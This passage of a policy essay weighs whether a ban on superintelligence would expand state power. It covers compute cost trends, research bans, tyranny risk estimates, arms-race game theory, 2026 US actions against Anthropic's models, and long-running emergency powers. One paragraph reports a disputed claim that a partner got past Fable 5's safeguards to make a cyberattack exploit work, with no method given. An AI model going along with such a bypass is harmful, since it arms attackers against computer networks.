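At the slower rate, the run would take two years on 16 H100s if started today and seven days if started 4.2 years from now. Over the same period, better algorithms alone would cut the cost from Barnett's $1 million to $10,000, and cheaper hardware would cut it further, to between $2,000 and $4,000. By MIRI's estimate of a home computer's capacity, even one such machine could finish the run in a year of continuous work after roughly four to five years of progress, although its smaller memory would make large models awkward to train.

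Governments could respond by lowering the compute thresholds, as the draft would allow, but then they would have to monitor many more people. If they left the thresholds unchanged, the runs they permitted would become more dangerous. After 4.2 years at the slower rate, a developer allowed to use 10^22 FLOP could do what takes 10^24 now.

The calculation still does not show when someone could build superintelligence at home. It tracks the decline in computation needed for a known capability, and nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. If it took 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the requirement would take 12.6 years to fall to 10^22 FLOP at the slower rate. The trend also comes from a period when thousands of researchers could work openly and test their ideas on large clusters, which they could not do under a ban.

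### Stopping the ideas

For that reason the draft would ban research as well as large training runs. The research ban would not have to be perfect. If it cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the hundredfold fall in cost would take about 25 years instead of 4.2. The plan could still work if many small discoveries leaked, but one large breakthrough might suddenly ruin it.

Barnett anticipated this reply. He thinks that halting progress in algorithms would take an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus, and police who suppressed "what is ordinarily considered free speech". The draft supports his point about speech, since it would forbid teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Defenders therefore have to either punish researchers for what they write and teach, or let people share new methods and eventually look for training runs in homes and small offices.

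How much force the research ban would need depends on how well ideas can be contained, and Bostrom is pessimistic about that, calling censorship "at best a stopgap measure". In his story of the easily made bomb, an American government tries to ban nuclear physics. It closes university departments and forces out staff and students, but it cannot explain why without giving away the secret. The excluded physicists speculate, some work out the secret, and a few tell their friends or publish. Scientists abroad make the same discovery independently.

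As more people become able to release a secret on their own, it becomes nearly certain that at least one of them will. Scher and colleagues count 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. If each independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking a prohibited method in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be over 99 per cent. But most of them would have nothing decisive to leak, especially after a few years without access to large experiments. A ban on AI would also have an advantage over Bostrom's imaginary ban on physics, because governments could explain the danger openly without telling anyone how to cause it.

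Some critics expect enforcement to spread well beyond AI research. The polemical essay *AI doomers will doom us* predicts that governments would have to police every kind of computation, abolish encryption, watch every chip factory and look for unusual uses of electricity. It expects the resulting authority to move on to other technologies that it considers dangerous. The draft would impose much of this monitoring on chip factories and large clusters, but it would not touch encryption on ordinary computers. The essay therefore predicts where such an authority would end up, and the only mechanism it gives is the authority's own wish to go on saving humanity. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the American libertarian magazine Reason, stays closer to the controls they ask for, which are much the same as those in the draft.

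*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay on plans to prevent the spread of dangerous AI, dismisses the idea of a "global totalitarian surveillance state" as obvious nonsense. It cites American export controls on AI chips and notes that governments already enforce similar rules in many sectors. This is a good reply to the claim that chip licensing is totalitarian, but a weaker one to Barnett, who worries about what governments would do decades later, when licensing chips no longer kept the technology scarce.

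### Belrose's odds of tyranny

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), a contribution to the same debate as Barnett's, Nora Belrose thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely. If governments did achieve one, she argued, the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she regards as an existential catastrophe in itself. In a comment on 21 September 2023, her rough estimates were a 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if efforts to enforce a pause worked, and a 1 to 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI, meaning a failure to make it pursue the goals its designers intend.

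Those numbers determine how much worse extinction would have to be than tyranny for the ban to be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a ban and *q* the chance of tyranny with one. If extinction is *k* times as bad as tyranny, the ban prevents an expected loss of *k* × *p* and causes an expected loss of *q*, so it is worthwhile only if *k* is greater than *q* / *p*.

| Chance of extinction without a ban | Break-even *k* if the ban brings a 30% chance of tyranny | Break-even *k* if it brings a 40% chance |
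|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 40 |
| 2% | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.44 |

On Belrose's figures, a ban would be worthwhile only if extinction were 15 to 40 times worse than tyranny. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, 3 to 4 times worse would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares put the risk far higher, and at 90 per cent the ban would be worthwhile even if tyranny were twice as bad as extinction. People who accept the same odds of tyranny can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban because they disagree about the danger of AI.

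They may also disagree about *k*. If, like Belrose, they treat permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, they may put *k* close to 1, and then even a 10 per cent risk of extinction would not justify the ban. But much depends on whether the tyranny would be permanent. One that fell after fifty years would be terrible, but its survivors could rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction.

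The calculation assumes that the ban removes the whole risk of extinction and that there is no risk of tyranny without it. Both assumptions are doubtful, and they favour opposite sides. Suppose the ban only halves a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and the chance of tyranny is 35 per cent with the ban and 15 per cent without it. The ban then raises the risk of tyranny by 20 percentage points and lowers the risk of extinction by 5, so *k* must exceed 4. With the same 10 and 35 per cent, the original assumptions gave 3.5. The two corrections nearly cancel in this example, but other plausible numbers would change the result greatly in either direction. The calculation also ignores wars fought over the ban and any benefits people lose by waiting for AI.

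The 30 to 40 per cent figure is the least secure. Belrose called it a ballpark figure and did not derive it. She wrote that she had no time to discuss the risk of tyranny and referred readers to Barnett and another contributor, Quintin Pope. David Manheim, who also took part in the debate, objected in the comments on her essay that the figure meant little without a description of the enforcement. Enforcement could mean a new world body with military powers that monitored and stopped chip production, or an ordinary treaty with inspections by several countries. Belrose answered that she gave the ordinary treaty some chance of working, but thought global governance would very likely be necessary and that most of the risk in her estimate came from that. If an ordinary treaty carried a tenth of her risk, the break-even value would fall from 15–40 to 1.5–4, with her other figures unchanged.

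Manheim also cited historical examples. Governments have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a totalitarian world government. They agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and backed a UN declaration against human cloning. These cases show that states can give up something useful without a world police force, but each was easier to restrict than AI is likely to be. Industry could replace CFCs with more expensive chemicals, and nuclear bombs do not make a country rich. The nuclear example is stronger evidence against Belrose's figure than against Barnett's argument, because bomb material is still hard to make after eighty years, while Barnett expects AI to become cheap.

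### The price of waiting

Bostrom has since made a different case against a very long ban in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure ageing and most disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without it and about 1,400 with it, if it does not kill them first. Building it increases their expected lifespan if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If its medical advances added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

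When Bostrom allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the danger is high and research is slow. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

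The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people now alive, but for many people future generations would be the main reason to accept a long delay. He does not calculate how enforcement would affect state power. But a pause of a few years would need much less enforcement than the decades Barnett has in mind, because fewer people could train a dangerous system before the pause ended.

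### Narrower remedies

Some of Bostrom's critics do not accept that a dangerous technology calls for mass surveillance. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* grants that Bostrom offers surveillance as one consideration among several, and it reads his "freedom tag" mostly as rhetoric, a concrete image of what enormous stakes might seem to justify. It still rejects his narrower claim about what mass surveillance would achieve.

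Bostrom himself describes ways to deal with particular dangers that would restrict liberty much less. In biology, governments could check the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, make suppliers verify their customers and protect whistleblowers. A small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine to synthesise it. Governments could also speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. The draft's plan to move chips into monitored data centres, where their owners could still use them remotely, resembles the DNA proposal. Both would control scarce machines so that the authorities do not have to watch everyone who might want to use them.

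Barnett prefers compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences to deploy powerful systems. Neither would require searching homes or banning lectures, but both depend on governments still being able to repair the damage, or withdraw a licence, after something went wrong. Manheim would have governments monitor computing power, apply existing laws to AI and negotiate an international regime that permitted only systems shown to be safe. Barnett worries that nobody could meet that standard for decades, which would make the regime an indefinite ban in practice.

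Bostrom warns that targeted measures cover only some dangers and may stop working as technology spreads. They suit AI while dangerous systems need computers that few people own. Faster improvement in methods would shorten that period, so its length depends partly on how much research governments are willing to suppress.

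## The argument that a race without a ban enlarges state power more

Defenders of a ban on superintelligence accept that it would give governments new powers, but they expect a race to give far greater powers to a government, a company or a handful of people in charge of either. Their case combines a prediction about superintelligence with a much older argument that arms races turn free countries into security states. Part of it can be checked, because governments extended their control over AI in 2025 and 2026 without any ban.

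### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their plan, since it would centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. They still hold that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". By default, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, possibly with government agencies and under minimal public oversight. If the company also made the system obey, perhaps one to ten people would control a technology that could give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power, and little would stop them from making their rule permanent. A ban would give societies time to build institutions first. They suggest that leaders could refuse to lift it until someone had dealt with the concentration of power.

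They do not derive the figure, though a chief executive, a few directors and a few officials would add up to about that number. Today these people need engineers, soldiers, courts and customers to cooperate with them. The argument works only if superintelligence would free them from that need.

It is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's main worry. A few people can rule through superintelligence only if it obeys them, and MIRI expects it would not. If superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of a dictatorship by its owners would be at most 10 per cent, well below the 30 to 40 per cent that Belrose gave for tyranny under a ban. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, the chance of dictatorship could be as high as 90 per cent. The fear of dictatorship therefore matters most to people who think engineers will probably keep control of superintelligence, and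 it gives them a reason to want a ban even if they dismiss the danger of extinction. Governments could also use weaker AI for surveillance and propaganda long before anyone built superintelligence, which adds to the risk on either view.

Scher and colleagues expect that the ban itself would give governments new powers to combine with existing ones. They point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that it controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They think multilateral control, narrowly drawn authority and transparency would reduce the danger of abuse. The precedents show that a democracy can hold such powers and remain a democracy, but also that it tends to keep them.

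### When both sides would rather not race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They examine what else would follow from the premises of the case for an American project to build superintelligence before China does. One premise is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They assume both premises for the sake of argument, without defending them.

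On those premises, they argue, a race could end in war, because a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. It could also end in loss of control, because a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden leap in ability, which would leave no time to develop new safety methods. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would refuse only if its makers had designed it to put the constitution above its operators. A hurried, secret project would leave little time to do that or to debate it publicly.

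This domestic danger also depends on the sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that rival states could keep up if abilities grew gradually. Rival companies and agencies inside the country presumably could too.

They call the resulting choice a trust dilemma. Each state would most like nobody to build superintelligence, but would rather race than be the only one to hold back. They illustrate it with these payoffs.

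| A state's choice | Its payoff if the other state refrains | Its payoff if the other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other state refrains. Refraining is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state does better by refraining whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, refraining would be the better choice even if the other state were 88 per cent likely to cheat, so inspections could be far from perfect. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a ban would also need little enforcement, since no state with even limited trust in the others would want to break it. Such a ban would require governments to do much less at home than the MIRI draft does, because officials would mostly have to look for enormous data centres, which satellites can see.

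This result depends almost entirely on the value of winning alone, set here at 2. If a leader put it at 8, racing would be worth 1 + 7*p*, and refraining would be better only if the other side were more than 33 per cent likely to refrain. At 12, racing would be worth 1 + 11*p*, which is always more than the 10*p* from refraining. The states would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races whatever the other does, and only penalties could sustain the ban.

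The leaders hardest to dissuade from racing for superintelligence are those who believe it would bring a military advantage and doubt that it is dangerous. Leaders who had never thought about it would have no reason to race, and those who saw the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do would want to stop. Scher and colleagues, who are trying to persuade the doubters, wrote that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Even a worried government might race if it distrusted its rival. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A state that cares only about its survival would race, because that is the smaller risk.

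Katzke and Futerman's ban would also depend on the threat of force. They reject Yudkowsky's plan for air strikes on rogue data centres as unnecessary, but only because they think the prospect of war with a frightened rival "may be enforcement enough". Governments would have to keep the intelligence services and armed forces that made that prospect believable. The argument is also limited to states and doesn't explain why a company or an individual would comply once training became cheap, which was Barnett's worry. Katzke and Futerman accept in a footnote that cheaper or more dispersed training would make control harder.

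They are also optimistic about telling a superintelligence project apart from ordinary AI. They argue that treaties work best when inspectors can easily distinguish a weapon from civilian products and when the economy does not depend on it. A model Anthropic released in June 2026 suggests that inspectors may find AI systems difficult to tell apart. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products built on that model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected organisations defending computer networks. Neither is a superintelligence, but an inspector who looked only at the training run could not have told the consumer product from the one with an unusual ability to carry out cyberattacks.

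### Arms races and the garrison state

The idea that military rivalry changes a country from within is much older than AI. Its best-known version is *The Garrison State* (1941), by the American political scientist Harold Lasswell. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, and Lasswell thought that societies under that threat might come to be ruled by what he called specialists on violence, who would also be skilled managers and propagandists. These rulers would make everyone work, direct production towards arms and replace elections with plebiscites. They would also have a reason to keep the fear of war alive, since their position depended on it. Lasswell thought this change was probable but that democrats might still prevent it.

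Daniel Deudney, an international relations theorist, turned the worry into an argument for arms control in *Bounding Power* (2007). He draws on a republican tradition in which free people are threatened both by violence from outside and by a government strong enough to prevent it. A country that arms against the first danger may bring on the second. He proposes that states restrain one another, so that none has to militarize and no world government has to rule them. Katzke and Futerman cite a later essay by Deudney and Devanshu Singh that extends this thinking to superintelligence, and they doubt that any constitution could restrain such power.

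Deudney's argument applies best to agreements that bind governments. When two states limit their missiles, they restrict their own armies, and ordinary citizens lose nothing. A ban on AI training and research would require the government to restrict companies, universities and individual programmers. Such a ban might relieve the outside pressure that creates garrison states but still require a sizeable agency to watch people at home.

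The United States during the Cold War is the obvious test of Lasswell's fear, and the country did better than he expected. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), Aaron Friedberg explains why four decades of rivalry with the Soviet Union did not produce a much larger American state. He credits public distrust of government, a constitution that divided power, and interest groups that fought taxes and controls. Congress never enacted Truman's plan for universal military training, and the draft ended in 1973. Private firms made most of the weapons, and no central agency planned the economy. Military spending fell from about 14 per cent of national output in 1953, during the Korean War, to under 5 per cent in the late 1970s.

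Friedberg mainly measured what the state took from society in money, men and control of industry, which is closest to coercion among the four measures of state power. He shows less about surveillance, secrecy and the president's freedom to act alone, which could grow without high taxes or a mass army. He describes how presidents relied on nuclear weapons, partly because these cost less than a large army. That choice may have helped these other three to grow, because nuclear weapons required secrecy and left the decision to fire them with one person.

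His explanation also weakens the arguments of both sides in the present dispute. If American institutions could resist the demands of an arms race, defenders of a ban have less reason to expect that a race must make the state too powerful. But the same institutions might also restrain a ban's inspectors, so critics of a ban would have less to fear too. Countries without such institutions would have little protection from the effects of either a race or a ban.

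This protection relied on the government's need for its citizens. Congress could refuse taxes, young men could resist the draft, and companies could lobby against controls. Superintelligence could weaken the protection, because a government whose machines did the research, production and fighting would have less reason to bargain with any of them. Friedberg's evidence comes from a race that needed millions of people, so it may not apply to the race Katzke and Futerman describe, whose winner might need very few.

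### What governments have done without a ban

The United States and the European Union have recently acquired or used several powers over AI, and the legal controls on those powers vary widely.

| Measure | Legal basis | Review available | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limited; courts can hear claims that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution | Withdrawn on 30 June 2026 without a ruling |
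| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | A 2018 law on supply chains for federal purchases, and an older defence procurement law | Federal courts | Upheld under the first law, set aside under the second |
| US controls on chip exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Limited, as for the June order | Still in use; a broader rule ended in 2025 |
| European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models | EU AI Act of 2024 | Court of Justice of the European Union | Available since August 2026 |
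| White House accord with AI companies | None, since it is voluntary | None, since it creates no legal duty | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

The June order took effect within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter demanding that it obtain a licence before any foreign national used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

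The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter can take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had sent these letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to almost all foreigners.

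It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers and never its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Under a 2016 rule, the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Officials might reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on its answers. But the regulations exempt the runnable version of a program from the rule about releases to foreigners within the United States, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal authority plausible, at least for the weights, but calls the letter "standardless". He adds that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives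 passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the single working exploit in the partner's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

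No court decided between them either. Legion, an American legal software company that employs Canadian developers, sued on 23 June. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, its chief executive asked what would prevent the government from doing the same to OpenAI. The department withdrew the order a week after the suit, and Legion then dropped its case, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. Another administration could therefore try the same legal theory.

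The government ended the episode with more commitments from Anthropic than it had before. When the order ended, the company promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, a share of its computing power and prompt warnings about serious misuse. Some of this built on almost two years of voluntary cooperation, and Anthropic says it wants such arrangements written into law. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

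The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is closer to what defenders of a ban fear. Anthropic had a $200 million defence contract but would not let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the company a significant risk to the department's supply chain in March 2026, and his officials ordered its products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

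Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August a federal judge in California set aside a designation under the older procurement law, which requires that "an adversary" might commit sabotage or subversion. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. It held that a supplier "manipulates" a product by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, objected that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a threat to national security, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In this case a government punished a company that tried to limit what the state could do with AI, and an appeals court allowed it. The case does not show that the military carried out mass surveillance,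 and Anthropic remained free to sell to other customers.

The history of chip controls gives the argument less support. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department issued a rule that capped chip exports by country and brought model weights under export control. Trump administration officials rescinded it in May 2025 because they thought it stifled American innovation. In this case, the government gave up a power because it wanted to stay ahead. It can still stop particular sales by private letter, and courts have little power to review those decisions because the 2018 act exempts them from the statute that normally governs judicial review of federal agencies.

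Europe chose published rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. The strictest duties are presumed to apply once training reaches 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training, so European officials supervise models that the draft would prohibit.

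The White House accord gives the state the least formal power. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). A company that breaks its promise commits no offence, though the June order had shown that the government could create difficulties for a developer it distrusted.

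These measures support the claim that state power over AI can grow without a ban, but they give weaker support to the claim that racing causes the growth. The June order and the European rules both restrict AI, so critics can fairly describe them as small samples of what a ban would bring. Only the Pentagon dispute arose directly from a government's wish to use AI more freely.

The contrast between Washington and Brussels suggests a narrower argument for the defenders. Just Security warns that without broader safety rules the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue one-off private orders, which leave the public uninformed. Written limits, even strict ones, might leave officials less room for favouritism. Some members of Congress want to write such limits into law. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill under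 which the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to slow or shut down their most advanced models after a catastrophic incident. The bill would settle who may give the order, but it would also make permanent a power that officials now improvise.

### Whether a ban would replace these powers

Critics of a ban can accept much of this and still object that a ban would add new powers to the existing ones. The MIRI draft would not require the United States to give up secret export letters or the power to exclude a supplier, and a government enforcing the ban would find the letters useful. Military rivalry would also continue. Katzke and Futerman think that a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable, and they leave autonomous drones, cyberweapons and systems that could design biological weapons to separate agreements. If those agreements failed, a country could have both the security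 state that Lasswell feared and the ban's inspectors.

A ban on building superintelligence would also leave governments free to use the AI they already have. The draft deliberately preserves existing models and the chips that run them. A police force does not need anything close to superintelligence to transcribe calls, search video or summarise the messages of millions of people, and Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance mattered because a model already on the market might be useful for it. A ban might even free computing power for this work, since chips that could no longer train new models could run existing ones.

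Defenders of a ban can answer that governments would have these tools in a race too, and would get better ones every year. A ban would at least stop that improvement and keep states from reaching the point where they no longer need the cooperation of their officials and soldiers. This is a good reply if a sudden leap to superintelligence is likely. If it is not, the ban prevents a remote danger to liberty but leaves governments with the tools they already have, which are the nearer danger.

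Settling the dispute would require comparing the same country under a ban and in a race over the same years, counting the powers its government gained and gave up. Nuclear history allows a rough version of this comparison. Britain and France built nuclear weapons, while Sweden and Switzerland considered doing so but decided against it, so a historian could ask whether secrecy and executive power grew more in Britain and France. The comparison would be imperfect because the countries differed in size, wars and alliances, and because renouncing the bomb never required a government to supervise thousands of private programmers.

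The early steps of MIRI's gradual path may eventually provide a better test. They would need little more than reporting rules at home. If Washington agreed on these steps with Beijing, then stopped sending private export letters and published its rules, the agreement would have replaced some of the government's existing powers. If Washington kept sending the letters while also imposing the reporting rules, the critics would have been right that a ban adds to those powers.

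## Whether emergency powers against proliferation come to an end

Critics would have much less reason to fear the powers used to enforce a ban if those powers ended once the danger had passed. Nobody can test this for AI yet, but the United States has fought the spread of chemical and biological weapons under declared emergencies since 1990, and of nuclear weapons since 1994. The UN Security Council has also ordered every state to pass laws against the spread of these weapons. These powers have existed long enough to show whether governments give them up.

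### Why emergency powers might last

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet effect in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government since the late nineteenth century. In his account, a war or a slump makes the public demand that officials act. Officials take new powers, and they prefer conscription and price controls to taxes because commands hide what the effort costs. When the crisis ends, they give up much of this power but not all of it. The new agencies have staff and clients who want to keep them, judges have approved things they once forbade, and people have got used to a larger government. Officials also keep old emergency laws that they can use again. Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks in March 1933 under a trade law that Congress had passed for the First World War.

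Higgs knew that American government was growing anyway, so he compared its size after each crisis with the size it would have reached on its earlier path. If a government is bigger ten years after a war, that alone doesn't show that the war caused the growth. His theory would be wrong as a general rule if powers usually fell back to that path, or if most of the growth had started before the crisis.

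The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben expects repeated emergencies to make decrees the normal way to govern, a worse outcome than the growth of emergency powers alone. In *State of Exception* (2005), he describes how a government claims that necessity justifies suspending part of the law, the executive issues decrees with the force of law, and parliament approves them afterwards. His main example is Germany, where Hitler's government suspended basic rights by decree in February 1933 and never restored them. Agamben's theory is hard to test because he treats laws that regulate emergencies as part of the same process. Emergencies that ended on time, with courts judging what officials had done, ought to count against the theory, but he could take even these as confirmation. The theory is still useful as a reason to check whether governments use decrees in place of statutes.

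Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). In their account, someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts the description, and the government then breaks rules that would normally bind it. These measures need not be permanent, and the three hoped that most issues would return to ordinary political bargaining. If a threat persists, however, they expect the response to settle into institutions whose urgency nobody questions any more. Governments that had to argue their case afresh each time, and sometimes lost, would be evidence against that expectation. Critics say the theory is vague about who the audience is, which makes it hard to observe whether the audience has accepted the threat.

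Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, deny that anyone has shown a general ratchet, in which every crisis permanently reduces liberty. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they point to harsh measures that ended: Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the jailing of critics during the First World War, and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second. American courts also protected speech far more strongly in 1970 than in 1910, despite the wars in between. Posner and Vermeule question why a ratchet would work in only one direction, since habit and interest groups can protect a restored liberty as well as a new power. When a power does survive a crisis, the reason may be that people found it useful.

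Posner and Vermeule's examples are mostly dramatic measures against people at home, who could sue, campaign and vote. Export licences and asset freezes affect fewer people, many of them foreigners. Posner and Vermeule could be right about internment and Higgs about licensing offices. Most powers against proliferation are more like licensing than internment.

All of this assumes that governments react strongly to existential threats. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears found that great powers have mostly failed to treat such threats as shared ones. He argues that joint action depends on whether the great powers agree. When they are rivals, each tends to describe the technology as something the other might use against it, and this view prevails over the view that it endangers everyone. He traces this pattern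 in the failure to control atomic energy in the 1940s and in the politics of AI.

If Sears is right, fear of AI is more likely to lead governments to declare separate national emergencies than to agree on a common ban. State power could then grow without the agreement that was supposed to justify it, much as defenders of a ban predict. Sears had few cases to study, however, and rivalry is easy to blame after talks have failed. Governments did cooperate to protect the ozone layer, although they gave up little military advantage by doing so.

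### The American emergency over weapons of mass destruction

On 16 November 1990, President George H. W. Bush declared an emergency over chemical and biological weapons and refused to sign a bill that would have made sanctions against their suppliers mandatory. The emergency let him punish suppliers at his discretion, so from the start it replaced a law that Congress had tried to enact.

President Clinton made this emergency part of a broader one with Executive Order 12938, of 14 November 1994, which also covered nuclear weapons and the missiles that deliver all three kinds. The order requires the Commerce Department to block exports that would help a foreign country acquire such weapons. It also bars federal agencies from buying from foreign companies that knowingly helped to spread chemical or biological weapons, and bans imports of those companies' products. Its legal basis is the International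 Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict trade and freeze property, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad.

Later presidents widened the order. In 1998 Clinton extended the penalties to foreigners who helped, or tried to help, with nuclear weapons or missiles. In 2005 George W. Bush issued Executive Order 13382, which freezes the American property of anyone officials judge to have helped proliferators and forbids Americans to deal with them. Officials can add people to the list of sanctioned names without warning them first. The first list had eight organisations, from North Korea, Iran and Syria, and officials have since added hundreds of names. An American who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to twenty years.

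The emergency ends each year on its anniversary unless, in the ninety days before, the president publishes a notice in the government's official journal and sends it to Congress. He needs no vote and offers no new evidence. A threat that has lasted more than two decades is hardly unusual, yet the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (2017), issued under Trump twenty-three years after the first declaration, and its *Notice on the Continuation of the National Emergency* (2021), issued under Biden four years later, both call it an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

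The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Proliferation of Weapons* (2025), dated 5 November 2025, was the thirty-first consecutive renewal and extends the emergency to 14 November 2026. As of 6 November 2026, nobody had confirmed a further renewal. Trump had renewed the emergency over Iran three days earlier. The two are easy to confuse because they share an anniversary, but the Iran notice does not cover weapons of mass destruction. The weapons emergency will lapse without its own notice, though a lapse would be surprising after thirty-one renewals.

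Emergencies of this kind often outlast their original cause. Iran released its American hostages in January 1981, yet the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends the emergency that President Carter declared over their capture into a forty-eighth year. The reasons it gives are that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their 1981 agreements. In September 2026 President Trump also renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the twenty-fifth year in a row, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

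What counts as a weapon has widened too. In December 2025 Trump signed an order declaring illicit fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and the main chemicals used to make it to be weapons of mass destruction. According to STL.News' *Fentanyl WMD Order Changes U.S. Fight With China* (2026), the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to use intelligence on weapons proliferation to look for smugglers, and defence officials to consider when the military could support law enforcement. Ordinary drug laws remain central to prosecutions. Still, the order applied a label meant for nerve gas to a drug problem, which is the kind of expansion that critics of a ban expect. Anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence would have to consider what else a president might label superintelligence.

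The weapons emergency has lasted and grown, as Higgs would predict. But his theory concerns powers that survive a crisis, and this crisis arguably never ended, since North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb twelve years after Clinton's order. Relying on emergency powers even after it was clear that the danger would last for decades looks more like a ratchet. Congress could have moved the powers into an ordinary statute and set their limits, and a president would then have needed its consent to widen them.

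### Export controls without a statute

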